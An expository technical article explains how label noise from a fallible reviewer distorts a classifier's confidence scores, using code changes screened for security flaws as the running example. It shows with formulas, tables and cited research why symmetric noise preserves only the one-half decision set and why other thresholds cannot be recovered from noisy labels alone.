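# Setting decision thresholds on a model's confidence when its labels are noisy

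## Background on confidence, noisy labels and decision thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Most classifiers also give each case a confidence between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the case belongs to the class in question. Organisations use this number by setting a decision threshold, such as blocking everything the model rates above 0.9. The threshold is easy to interpret if the model learned from correct labels. But labels often come from a person or program that makes mistakes, and the confidence then reflects the label that person or program would have given, which may be wrong.

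Suppose a company wants a model to screen proposed code changes for security flaws. For some years a reviewer has labeled changes as harmful or harmless, and some of the labels are wrong. The company trains a model, called the student, on these labels. The student gives each new change a confidence that it is harmful, and someone must decide which changes to block, which to pass unread and which to send to a human. Whether a confidence of 0.26 is low enough to pass a change unread depends on how the reviewer's mistakes affected that number.

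Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub already offer agents that look for vulnerabilities in a change before a project merges it into the main code. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 real changes from nine widely used projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change introduced a vulnerability or failed to remove one, and the project merged it before anyone reported the flaw. If a merge is treated as a label of "harmless", a student trained on merge decisions would have learned from 265 wrong labels from these changes alone. Eight frontier models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. A wrong explanation counted as a miss even when the model pointed to a file that held the flaw, which happened in 68% of the misses. A supervisor who recorded only "harmful" or "harmless" would have got many of those cases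 right for the wrong reason.

### Clean and noisy posteriors

The supervisor is whoever or whatever supplies the training labels. A change's clean label is the true answer, and its noisy label is the answer the supervisor recorded. In the code-review case, "positive" means harmful.

Write x for everything the student sees of a change, and picture 100 changes that look the same to it. If 20 of them are harmful, the clean posterior p(x), the probability that the true answer is positive, is 0.2. The flip rate f(x) is the probability that the supervisor records the wrong answer. Say the reviewer gets one in ten of these changes wrong, harmful and harmless alike, so that f(x) = 0.1. The reviewer then writes "harmful" on 18 of the 20 harmful changes and on 8 of the 80 harmless ones. That makes 26 in all, and the noisy posterior q(x), the probability that the recorded answer is positive, is 0.26.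 In symbols:

q(x) = p(x)(1 − f(x)) + (1 − p(x)) f(x)

The first term counts true positives that the supervisor got right, and the second counts true negatives that the supervisor got wrong. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives the general form, in which harmful and harmless changes have separate flip rates.

Unlimited noisy data would reveal q(x) exactly and nothing more, so a student with enough data and capacity can at best report q(x) as its confidence. In the example, even this ideal student reports 0.26 when the true probability is 0.2. Real students deviate from q(x), and *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student that closely imitates a badly calibrated teacher inherits much of the teacher's miscalibration.

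The level set at a threshold t is the set of cases whose clean posterior exceeds t. If three changes have clean posteriors of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7, the level set at 0.1 contains the last two and the level set at one half contains only the last. The Bayes classifier gives each case its most probable true label, so with two classes, the cases it labels positive form the level set at one half. It labels the change at 0.2 harmless, and it will be wrong on one in five changes with that posterior. No rule that uses only x can make fewer mistakes on them.

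### Two sources of doubt

A student model's confidence can be middling because its input leaves the true answer uncertain or because the labeller makes mistakes. These causes have different remedies, but the noisy posterior reflects both without separating them.

Yang and colleagues describe a flaw of the first sort in Wasmtime, a program that runs other people's code in isolation. A change made one part of the program expect a new kind of table index, but a caller still passed the old kind. The flaw depended on code outside the change, so even a careful reader who saw only the edited lines could not have been sure whether it existed. Giving the student the whole repository could move p(x) towards 0 or 1, but it would not prevent reviewers from misreading code.

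METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides a rough measurement of labeller error in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted about 68% of them. This is not a flip rate for security verdicts, because the maintainers judged style as well as function, worked without the usual automated tests, and were reviewing old changes. They also rated the average change as about 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over small problems. Even so, an approval that is reversed about a third of the time on a second review is an unreliable label.

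Menon and colleagues use "noise" only for errors in the recorded label, which come on top of any uncertainty in the true label. *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) distinguishes three labels for each case: the recorded one, the true one and the Bayes-optimal one, which is the Bayes classifier's answer. Suppose a change with p(x) = 0.2 is harmful and the reviewer misses it. The true label is "harmful", but the reviewer's mistaken label, "harmless", matches the Bayes-optimal one. The Bayes-optimal label is guaranteed to match the true one only when the input determines the true label. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) states this condition as a clean posterior of exactly 0 or 1.

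Each row of the next table gives a different possible account of the same 100 look-alike changes. In every row the reviewer writes "harmful" 26 times, so we can't tell the mixture from the recorded answers.

| Truly harmful | Flip rate | Harmful, recorded harmful | Harmless, recorded harmful | Total recorded harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
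| 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 26 | 26 |

In the top row, the reviewer never errs and a quarter of the changes are dangerous, whereas in the bottom row every change is safe and all 26 alarms are mistakes. More labels from the same reviewer would only confirm how often that reviewer raises an alarm, which doesn't help distinguish between the two cases.

A quantity is identified if the distribution of the noisy data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes its value. If someone knows that the flip rate is 0.1, then p(x) is identified, because only the second row is left. If they know only that the flip rate is below one half and equal for harmful and harmless changes, p(x) could be anything from 0 to 0.26, and the data do not determine whether the change belongs to the level set at 0.1.

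### Three kinds of label noise

What we can infer from noisy labels depends on the pattern of the labeling errors, so any claim about a threshold requires an assumption about that pattern.

Under symmetric noise, the label on any given case is equally likely to flip whether the true label is positive or negative. The flip rate is below one half and may differ from case to case. For example, a reviewer whose "block" and "approve" buttons sit side by side sometimes hits the wrong one, whichever they intended. This might happen one time in ten on long changes late in the day and one time in a hundred on short ones. The table above assumes symmetric noise.

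With monotone noise, the flip rate rises as a case gets closer to 50-50, under conditions that make q(x) increase with p(x). Borderline calls are an example. In *SecDrift* (2026), two reviewers judged 90 AI-written programs from categories in which an automatic scanner had flagged nothing. They agreed on 75, and the 15 disagreements clustered in weak cryptography and cross-site scripting (flaws that let an attacker's script run on a web page), where the line between secure and vulnerable is a judgment call. If each program has a true answer, at least 15 of the 180 verdicts were wrong, about 8%. The share could be higher, since two reviewers can make the same mistake and agree.

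Menon and colleagues consider this pattern plausible wherever humans do the labelling, because people make more mistakes on intrinsically harder cases. For example, a clear change with p(x) = 0.05 and a flip rate of 0.02 has a noisy posterior of 0.068, while a doubtful one with p(x) = 0.3 and a flip rate of 0.2 has a noisy posterior of 0.38. The noise raises the two values by quite different amounts but preserves their order. *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model* (2021) describes a more extreme version, in which annotators always label clear cases correctly but give answers unrelated to the truth on confusing ones, so collecting more labels doesn't help on a case that is certain to confuse them.

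Class-conditional noise flips the labels of truly positive examples at one fixed rate and those of truly negative examples at another. Code reviewers who are not looking for security problems produce roughly this kind of noise. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 developers review a change with two planted vulnerabilities. Developers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect the vulnerabilities than those given no such instruction. Reviewers without the instruction label many harmful changes "harmless" and presumably invent few flaws. The fit is loose, because a strict class-conditional model would need the same miss rate for every flaw, however hard it is to spot. Automated tests can err in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests that come with a code change can be overly strict because they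 were written to check that specific change, so a correct alternative may fail them.

Unequal noise rates greatly affect what one can learn. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) considers every distribution of cases, true answers and recorded answers that fits the noisy data under class-conditional noise. It shows that, even if one knows how common each class is, these distributions all lead to the same Bayes classifier only when there are two classes of equal size. Harmful code changes don't meet this condition, because they make up far less than half of all changes in any ordinary project.

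### Why an overseer may have only noisy labels

The natural remedy is to get better labels, and sometimes that only takes money. In code review, however, careful human review is becoming scarcer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, as AI tools came to write most of its code. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of changes to about 21%, while silent approvals held at around half. Automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company was unusually keen on AI. The rate at which it reverted changes did not rise, so these figures do not show that its code got worse. But a student model trained on its reviews would learn from many approvals with no sign of how closely anyone read the change, and from many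 verdicts by other models. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI-generated changes on GitHub get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do take place.

The problem is harder when nobody can supply correct labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a model more capable than any human that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code is safe to run, so a safety classifier trained on their judgments would learn from a supervisor weaker than itself. To study this with present models, the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on true answers, had it label new cases, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, a method called weak-to-strong training. They measured the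 result by the performance gap recovered. If the supervisor gets 60% right, and the strong model gets 75% right with the supervisor's labels but would get 90% right with true ones, it has recovered half of the gap.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. This recovered roughly half of the performance gap between the supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels, and nearly 80% with an added training term that pushes the student towards confident answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported a search for better methods by nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. On a pair of small open models, the copies recovered 97% of the gap, against 23% for two human researchers. The best method recovered 47% on coding tasks not used in the search, and it gave no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 with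 Anthropic's production training.

These results are less reassuring than they look for someone setting a threshold. Accuracy on a two-way question depends only on whether the student's confidence is above or below 0.5. A student could close the whole gap while giving a confidence of 0.4 to a change whose clean posterior is 0.02. Burns and colleagues also stress that a weak supervisor's errors depend on the case and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise. They could measure the gap only because they had the true answers, which the overseer of a superhuman model would not have.

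### Choosing a cutoff and knowing what it guarantees

In the code-review case, flagging, abstaining and deferring use the clean posterior p(x) differently. When a missed flaw is worse than a false alarm, the decision to flag a change depends on whether p(x) exceeds a threshold set by the relative harm of the two errors, which is often far from one half. The decision to abstain, or give no answer, depends on whether p(x) is close enough to 0 or 1 for an answer to be worth the risk. Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex Security lowered a model's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it abstained. Deferring a case to a human or another model requires both p(x) and some knowledge of how often that reviewer errs on such cases.

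The company can only set a cutoff on the student's confidence. Suppose it passes every change below 0.3. The 100 changes in the table then go through, and under symmetric noise anywhere from 0 to 26 of them may be harmful. The company can be sure only that more of them are harmless than harmful, because symmetric noise never moves a case's probability across one half. That isn't enough assurance if it can tolerate only one harmful change in a hundred.

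Even that statement no longer holds if the flip rates can differ both between cases and between classes. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that in this setting no method that uses noisy samples alone can guarantee an excess error below a level proportional to the average noise rate. Guaranteeing a lower excess error requires clean samples or strong assumptions. Whoever sets the cutoff therefore has to state which assumption about the supervisor's mistakes they rely on, then work out which values of p(x) remain possible on each side of the cutoff.

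## Why symmetric noise leaves only the one-half set known

Suppose the reviewer's mistakes are symmetric and the flip rates are unknown. With unlimited labels, the company can still find every change that is more likely harmful than harmless, but no method can find the changes that pass any other threshold, such as 10% or 90%.

### Why the noise never moves a case across one half

Write p, q and f for the three values on a single case. Multiplying out the formula for the noisy posterior gives

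q = f + (1 − 2f)p

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2)

Because f is below one half, the factor 1 − 2f is positive and never larger than 1. The noise therefore shrinks a case's distance from one half but keeps the case on the same side. A change with p = 0.2 lies 0.3 below one half. With a flip rate of 0.1, the factor is 0.8, so q lies 0.24 below one half, at 0.26. With a flip rate of 0.4, the factor is 0.2 and q is 0.44. Even with a flip rate of 0.49, q is 0.494, still below one half.

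The equation holds for each case separately, so the flip rate f can vary freely between cases as long as it stays below one half. The cases with q above one half are then exactly those with p above one half, so unlimited noisy data determine the Bayes classifier. The argument fails if f reaches one half, because q is then one half whatever p is. It also fails if harmful and harmless changes have different flip rates.

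Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014) proved an earlier version of this result in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*. They showed that training can be noise-tolerant, meaning that learning from noisy labels gives a classifier as accurate on clean data as learning from clean labels would, even when flip rates vary between cases. Their proof assumes that the input determines the true answer. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018) dropped that assumption in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, the journal version of their 2016 paper. This extension is important for setting a threshold because, if every clean posterior is 0 or 1, thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all pick out the same cases.

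### Why every other threshold depends on the flip rate

For a fixed flip rate, q rises with p. So p exceeds a threshold t exactly when q exceeds the value it would have at p = t, which is f + (1 − 2f)t. Rearranged, this is Proposition 5 of the 2016 paper by Menon and colleagues, for the symmetric case:

p > t exactly when q > t + f(1 − 2t)

The noise moves the cutoff by f(1 − 2t). This shift is zero when t is one half and depends on f at any other threshold. The next table gives the cutoff on q for each threshold on p.

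| Threshold on p | Cutoff on q if f = 0 | If f = 0.1 | If f = 0.2 | If f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.206 | 0.402 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Suppose the company wants a human to read every change with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, and the student gives two changes a confidence of 0.2 each. One is short, and the reviewer gets 5% of such changes wrong. Its cutoff is 0.14 and its clean posterior is about 0.17, so a human needs to read it. The other is long, and the reviewer gets 15% of such changes wrong. Its cutoff is 0.22 and its clean posterior is about 0.07, so it can go through unread. Because both changes have the same confidence, no single cutoff on the student's confidence can treat both correctly.

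Menon and colleagues conclude that, under symmetric noise, the usual way of learning from noisy labels does not extend to performance measures other than accuracy. Their examples include the balanced error, which averages the error rates on the two classes, and the F-score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positives the model flags. For many such measures, the best rule thresholds p at a value that depends on the data and is usually not one half.

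The formula rules out a fixed cutoff on q, but a method might still infer the flip rates from the noisy data and adjust the cutoff for each case. Ruling that out requires showing that the noisy data are compatible with different answers.

### Two explanations of the same noisy data

Take any set of noisy posteriors, leaving aside cases where q is exactly one half. Here are two explanations for them, which extend the top and bottom rows of the table of 100 look-alike changes to every case:

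- **Perfect reviewer.** The flip rate is 0 everywhere, so p = q. The labels are correct, and a middling q means that the input leaves the true answer uncertain.
- **Clear-cut changes.** Every change has a definite answer given its input. Those with q above one half are all harmful, and those with q below one half are all harmless. The reviewer errs more often on harder changes, with a flip rate equal to the smaller of q and 1 − q.

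The perfect-reviewer explanation reproduces q by construction, and the clear-cut explanation reproduces it too. Under the clear-cut explanation, a change with q = 0.8 has a clean posterior of 1 and a flip rate of 0.2, so the reviewer writes "harmful" 80% of the time. A change with q = 0.2 has a clean posterior of 0 and the same flip rate, so the reviewer writes "harmful" 20% of the time. In general, p = 1 and f = 1 − q reproduce q when q is above one half, and p = 0 and f = q reproduce it when q is below one half. All the flip rates are below one half, so both explanations satisfy the assumption of symmetric noise.

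The table applies them to four groups of changes.

| Noisy posterior q | Perfect reviewer: p | Perfect reviewer: f | Clear-cut changes: p | Clear-cut changes: f | All possible values of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 |

Both explanations put the groups at 0.8 and 0.95 in the level set at a threshold of one half. If the company wants to block changes that are more than 90% likely to be harmful, it should block only the group at 0.95 if the reviewer is perfect, but both groups if the changes are clear-cut. If it wants to read every change that is more than 10% likely to be harmful, it should read the group at 0.2 if the reviewer is perfect, but it can skip that group if the changes are clear-cut, because the group is then entirely safe.

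Both worlds produce the same noisy data, so any training method gives the same result in both, and the resulting decision about the group at 0.8 is wrong in one of them. Using a larger model or testing on held-out labels from the same reviewer would not help, because the results would still be the same in both worlds.

The same argument applies to every threshold t other than one half. If t is above one half, the two explanations differ on every case with q above one half and no higher than t. If t is below one half, they differ on every case with q between t and one half. So the noisy data do not determine the level set at t if any cases fall in that range.

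One might object that these are extremes, since no real reviewer is perfect and no real codebase consists only of clear-cut changes. But the flip rate can take any value between the extremes, and solving the equation for p gives

p = (q − f)/(1 − 2f)

For q = 0.8, the flip rate f can be anything from 0 to 0.2, and p rises from 0.8 to 1 as f increases. p exceeds 0.9 only if f exceeds 0.125. If the reviewer errs on 10% of these changes, p is 0.875, and if the reviewer errs on 15%, p is about 0.93. Both error rates are believable, but the company should block the changes under only one of them.

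### Why assuming monotone noise does not help

Both explanations already satisfy monotone noise, a more realistic assumption about human error, so making that assumption does not rule out either one.

Menon and colleagues define this kind of noise using a score that must be higher for cases with a higher clean posterior. As the score increases, the flip rate must not decrease until the highest-scored case whose clean posterior is at most one half, and must not increase after that. The definition also places a condition on the gap between the flip rates for true positives and true negatives, which holds automatically when the two rates are equal.

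The score here is q itself. If the reviewer is perfect, p equals q, so the ranking is right, and the flip rate is zero everywhere, so it neither rises nor falls. If the changes are clear-cut, p jumps from 0 to 1 as q crosses one half, so every harmful change outranks every harmless one. The flip rates of the four groups are then 0.05, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05, which rise and fall as the definition requires. In this case the harder changes are those near the line between harmful and harmless, even though every change has a definite answer.

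In the clear-cut explanation, a case with q exactly one half would need a flip rate of one half, which the assumption rules out. Menon and colleagues also require all flip rates to stay below some fixed limit under one half. Capping the flip rate at, say, 0.4 meets this requirement. Cases with q between 0.4 and 0.6 then keep some real uncertainty (q = 0.45 gives p = 0.25), and all others still have definite answers. As long as some cases have q between 0.4 and 0.5, the capped version also meets the monotone conditions. The capped version and the perfect-reviewer explanation still give different answers about whether cases with q between 0.6 and 0.9 pass a threshold of 0.9.

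The same paper includes a smooth version of this pair, credited to earlier work by Du and Cai. Suppose each case has a score z and is truly positive if z is above zero and truly negative otherwise. Suppose also that the labeller flips the label with probability 1/(1 + e^|z|), which is highest at z = 0. The noisy posterior is then 1/(1 + e^−z), the curve that logistic regression fits. Perfect labels would produce the same distribution of data if the cases were ambiguous and their clean posterior followed that curve. At z = 1.39, a label is positive with probability of about 0.8 in both situations. So even a perfect logistic fit to the company's labels gives no evidence about whether those labels are correct.

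Monotone noise guarantees that sorting changes by q also sorts them by p. But the company can know that one change is riskier than another without knowing whether either passes 90%.

### Why noise-robust training does not help either

The methods considered here for training on noisy labels aim at the Bayes classifier, which requires only the one-half set, so they won't necessarily give a company clean probabilities.

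One approach changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Ghosh and colleagues study losses for which the penalties under the two possible labels always add up to the same constant C. If a prediction has penalty L under the true label, its penalty under the opposite label is C − L. Flipping the label with probability f therefore makes the expected penalty

(1 − f)L + f(C − L) = (1 − 2f)L + fC

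If f is the same everywhere, this rescales all the penalties equally, so the best classifier doesn't change, even when the model can only represent simple rules. If f varies, noisier cases count for less, and the best simple rule might misclassify them to do better on others. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by assuming that some classifier gets every case right, which makes that classifier best however much each case counts. Menon and colleagues avoid it by allowing the model to represent any rule.

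Models trained with these losses do not output useful probabilities. Because the penalties for a positive and a negative label sum to a constant, the expected penalty on a case is (2p − 1) times the penalty for a positive label, plus a term that doesn't depend on the model's output. Training therefore pushes the output to one extreme if p is above one half and to the other if p is below, so the best output is the same for p = 0.6 as for p = 0.99. A company that trained its student this way could tell which changes are more likely harmful than not, but it would have no useful number to compare with 0.9.

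Most classifiers that output probabilities are trained with the log loss, which does not have a constant sum. A sufficiently flexible model trained with it on unlimited data learns q, which is at least on the correct side of one half. Menon and colleagues point out that such losses still lead to the Bayes classifier under symmetric noise.

A different approach selects or corrects the labels before training. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) looks for "distilled examples", whose labels match the answer the Bayes classifier would give on clean data. A model trained on enough of them converges to the Bayes classifier. But a change with p = 0.8 always has the distilled label "harmful", so a student that learned these labels perfectly would report a confidence of 1. That is further from 0.8 than the confidence of a student trained on perfect labels would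 be.

### What a high or low confidence still guarantees

The company can still draw some conclusions about thresholds other than one half. Symmetric noise pulls q towards one half, so p is always on the same side of one half as q and at least as far from it. Menon and colleagues describe this as the noise compressing the range of the clean posterior.

If q is above 0.9, then p is above 0.9 too. But p can be above 0.9 when q is not. For example, a change that is certainly harmful has q = 0.8 if the reviewer misses it one time in five. Similarly, if q is below 0.1, then p is below 0.1, but a change with p below 0.1 can have a q well above 0.1. So for a threshold of 0.9, p is certainly above the threshold when q is above 0.9, certainly below it when q is below one half, and could be on either side when q is in between. For a threshold of 0.1, the undetermined changes are those with q between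 0.1 and one half.

So a company that blocks every change with q above 0.9 will block only changes that are more than 90% likely to be harmful, but it may let through many others that should be blocked. A company that lets changes through without human review only when q is below 0.01 will meet a limit of one harmful change in a hundred, but it may send many safe changes to human reviewers.

This guarantee is less useful when the reviewer makes more mistakes. Since p lies between 0 and 1, q is always at least the flip rate away from both 0 and 1. If the reviewer gets at least 5% of every kind of change wrong, q stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so the company that passes only changes with q below 0.01 will pass nothing. If the reviewer gets at least 10% of every kind wrong, a rule that blocks changes with q above 0.9 blocks nothing, even if some changes are certainly harmful.

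The guarantee applies to q(x), and a real student's confidence may differ from it. An overconfident student might report 0.95 where q is 0.85, and p could then be below 0.9. A less obvious problem arises when a student is well calibrated on the noisy labels but fails to distinguish between different kinds of change. Suppose it gives the same confidence to 100 changes. Of these, 85 are obviously harmful, and the reviewer always labels them correctly. The other 15 are harmless but confusing, and the reviewer wrongly labels 6 of them harmful. The reviewer therefore labels 91 changes harmful, so a confidence of 0.91 matches the noisy labels exactly, even though only 85% of the changes are harmful.

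The noise in this example is symmetric within each kind of change (the flip rate is 0 for obvious changes and 0.4 for confusing ones), but not in the mixture the student sees, where only harmless changes get wrong labels. Checking the student's calibration on held-out noisy labels would not reveal the problem.

### How much accuracy the noise can cost

The results so far assume unlimited data. With limited data, a student will put some cases on the wrong side of one half. Menon and colleagues bound the resulting excess error in Proposition 4 of their 2016 paper, by comparing the student's excess error on clean labels with that on noisy labels. Excess error is the student's error rate minus that of the Bayes classifier.

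Suppose the student calls a change with p = 0.8 harmless. It will be wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%, an excess of 0.6. In general, the excess on such a case is |2p − 1| when we count clean labels and |2q − 1| when we count noisy ones. The equation for one half, multiplied by two, shows that the noisy excess is 1 − 2f times the clean excess. Dividing by this factor and averaging over all cases gives

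clean excess error ≤ noisy excess error / (1 − 2f_max)

where f_max is the highest flip rate on any case. If f_max is 0.4, the bound multiplies the noisy excess by 5, so a student within one percentage point of the best possible score on noisy labels is within five points of the best possible score on clean ones. If f_max is 0.49, the multiplier is 50 and the bound is nearly useless at that level of noisy error. Menon and colleagues therefore add a version that also uses the average of 1/(1 − 2f), which gives a better bound when only a few cases are very noisy.

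The bound depends on the noise being symmetric. Im and Grigas proved that without symmetry, no method can guarantee from noisy labels alone that the excess error on clean labels will shrink to zero.

Even with symmetry, the company learns only how far the student is from the best possible (Bayes) classifier, not how accurate that classifier is. If the four groups in the earlier table are equally common, the Bayes classifier disagrees with the reviewer's labels 12.5% of the time. These disagreements are all the classifier's mistakes if the reviewer is perfect, but if the changes are clear-cut, they are all the reviewer's mistakes and the classifier is never wrong.

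### What the experiments tested

Menon and colleagues tested their theory in both papers on data with known true labels or probabilities. The results support the claim about one half, but neither paper tests any other threshold on the clean posterior.

In the 2016 paper, Menon and colleagues report a synthetic test in which every case had a definite answer and the noise was heaviest near the boundary between the classes. A model trained on the noisy labels was 99.46% accurate on the true ones. The noise made the noisy posterior exactly logistic, so perfect labels for ambiguous cases could have produced the same training data. In that case, the same model would have been only about 84% accurate. The researchers knew which figure was right because they had generated the true labels themselves.

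In the 2018 paper, Menon and colleagues used 16 equally common cases with clean posteriors of 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 1. They gave the case at one half a flip rate of 0.49 and the other fifteen a common rate, which they set at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in turn. As the number of noisy labels grew, the excess error on clean labels went to zero in every setting. (The very noisy case could not add to it, since both answers are equally good when p is one half.)

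With a common flip rate of 0.4, the noisy posteriors run only from about 0.41 to 0.6. Two of the 16 cases have clean posteriors above 0.9, but their noisy posteriors are about 0.59 and 0.6. An ideal student would make no excess errors at a cutoff of one half, but a cutoff of 0.9 on its confidence would flag neither case.

The same paper tests the Isotron, an algorithm that learns both a score for each case and a rising curve that converts scores to probabilities. After training on 5,000 noisy labels, its estimates closely matched the noisy posterior. In that test, a case with a clean posterior of 0.9 had a flip rate of about 0.15 and a noisy posterior of about 0.78, so a perfect Isotron would have output 0.78.

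Both papers also used images of handwritten digits from the USPS and MNIST collections. Menon and colleagues report that the share of flipped labels in the 2016 tests reached 43.76% on USPS and 44.63% on MNIST. In the 2018 tests, the models had to distinguish 0 from 9 on USPS and 6 from 7 on MNIST, and the researchers repeated each test 25 times with fresh noise. At the noisiest setting, the Isotron was 99.25% accurate on the clean MNIST labels and logistic regression was 93.56% accurate. On USPS, where both had been above 99% without noise, they fell to 72.35% and 70.09%. The theory guarantees the right answers only with enough data and a suitable model, so these results don't contradict it, but they show how far a model can fall short in practice.

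All these digit results are accuracies, so a model that gave every 6 a confidence of 0.51 would score the same as one that gave them all 0.99.

Menon and colleagues also ran the Isotron on twelve benchmark datasets without adding noise, and it had the highest accuracy on nine. They take this as a sign that monotone noise describes real labelling to some extent. But perfect labels for ambiguous cases could have given the Isotron the same advantage, because Menon and colleagues prove that data of the kind the Isotron can fit is still of that kind after monotone noise.

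## Checking whether the noise spares one half or keeps the order

The one-half result holds only if the reviewer misses harmful changes at the same rate as they falsely flag harmless changes that look the same. Nothing about reviewing code makes those rates equal. When they differ, a company that blocks everything above one half is using the wrong cutoff and can't detect the mistake from the student's confidence.

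### How unequal flip rates move one half

Let the miss rate a be the probability that the reviewer records a truly harmful change as harmless, and let the false-alarm rate b be the probability that they record a truly harmless change as harmful. The noisy posterior is then

q = b + (1 − a − b)p

The two rates must add up to less than 1, because otherwise a "harmful" verdict would not make harm any more likely. Menon and colleagues derive the cutoff on q that matches a threshold t on p for any such pair of rates:

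p > t exactly when q > b + (1 − a − b)t

For a threshold of one half, this cutoff is 1/2 + (b − a)/2, which equals one half only if a = b.

Suppose the reviewer misses 30% of harmful changes and falsely flags 5% of harmless ones. The right cutoff on q is then 0.5 + (0.05 − 0.30)/2 = 0.375. A change with p = 0.6 has q = 0.44, so the reviewer calls most such changes harmless even though most are harmful. If the company keeps its cutoff at one half, it lets through every change with p up to about 0.69.

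Unequal rates also break the guarantee for low confidences, because they pull q towards b/(a + b) instead of one half. For this reviewer b/(a + b) is about 0.14, so a change with q = 0.2 has a p of about 0.23. The error is worst with a reviewer who never raises a false alarm, because p is then q/(1 − a), which is higher than q for every risky change. If that reviewer misses 90% of flaws, changes with q = 0.01 are harmful 10% of the time. A company that passed them because it allows one harmful change in a hundred would exceed that limit tenfold.

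### The set that class-conditional noise preserves

Under class-conditional noise, a and b are the same for every case. The noisy data then determine one set of cases, though usually not the one-half set. Let π be the base rate, the share of all changes that are truly harmful, which is also the mean of p. The mean of q, written q̄, is the share of changes that the reviewer records as harmful. Averaging the formula for q over all changes gives q̄ = b + (1 − a − b)π, and subtracting this from the formula gives

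q − q̄ = (1 − a − b)(p − π)

The factor 1 − a − b is positive, so p is above its mean exactly when q is above its mean, q̄. The company can find q̄ by counting "harmful" verdicts, without knowing a or b. If 10% of changes are harmful, the reviewer in the example records 11.5% as harmful, and the changes with q above 0.115 are those with p above 0.1. The company learns which changes are riskier than average, but not the average risk.

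In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) derive the same set differently, using the likelihood ratio, which compares how common a kind of change is among harmful changes with how common it is among harmless ones. This ratio exceeds 1 exactly when p exceeds the base rate. They prove that every cutoff on the true ratio has a matching cutoff on the ratio between the recorded classes. If both recorded classes contain some mistakes, only a cutoff of 1 stays the same.

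Flagging everything above the base rate minimises the balanced error, which gives harmful and harmless changes equal weight as groups. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) shows that one can minimise the balanced error without knowing the noise rates. Blanchard and colleagues credit the same work with proving that no other measure built from the two classes' error rates has this property. Ordinary error therefore lacks it, and *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that minimising ordinary error can be infeasible with corrupted labels and no further information.

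Symmetric noise that varies between cases has the opposite effect, since it preserves the one-half set but not the base-rate set. Someone who knows only that the labels are noisy therefore can't tell which set to trust.

### Why equal class sizes rescue the Bayes classifier

The base-rate set explains why Bakshi and Maity, in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, found the Bayes classifier identified only for two classes of equal size when the class shares are known but the flip rates are not. Putting p = 1/2 into the last equation gives the cutoff on q for the Bayes classifier:

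q̄ + (1 − a − b)(1/2 − π)

If half of all changes are harmful, the second term is zero and the cutoff is q̄. The reviewer in the example would then record 37.5% of changes as harmful, which matches the cutoff of 0.375 found above. If the classes differ in size, the cutoff depends on a + b, which π and q̄ do not determine because they give only one equation for two unknown rates.

In each row of the next table, 10% of changes are harmful and the reviewer records 11.5% as harmful. All three rows fit the same noisy data, as long as every change has a q between 0.08 and 0.5.

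| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cutoff on q for p above 0.5 | Cutoff on q for p above 0.9 | p of a change with q = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.017 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.375 | 0.635 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

A change that the reviewer would flag 44% of the time is probably harmless in the top row and very probably harmful in the bottom row. Even though the company knows the exact share of harmful changes, it can't tell whether this change's probability of being harmful is above or below one half.

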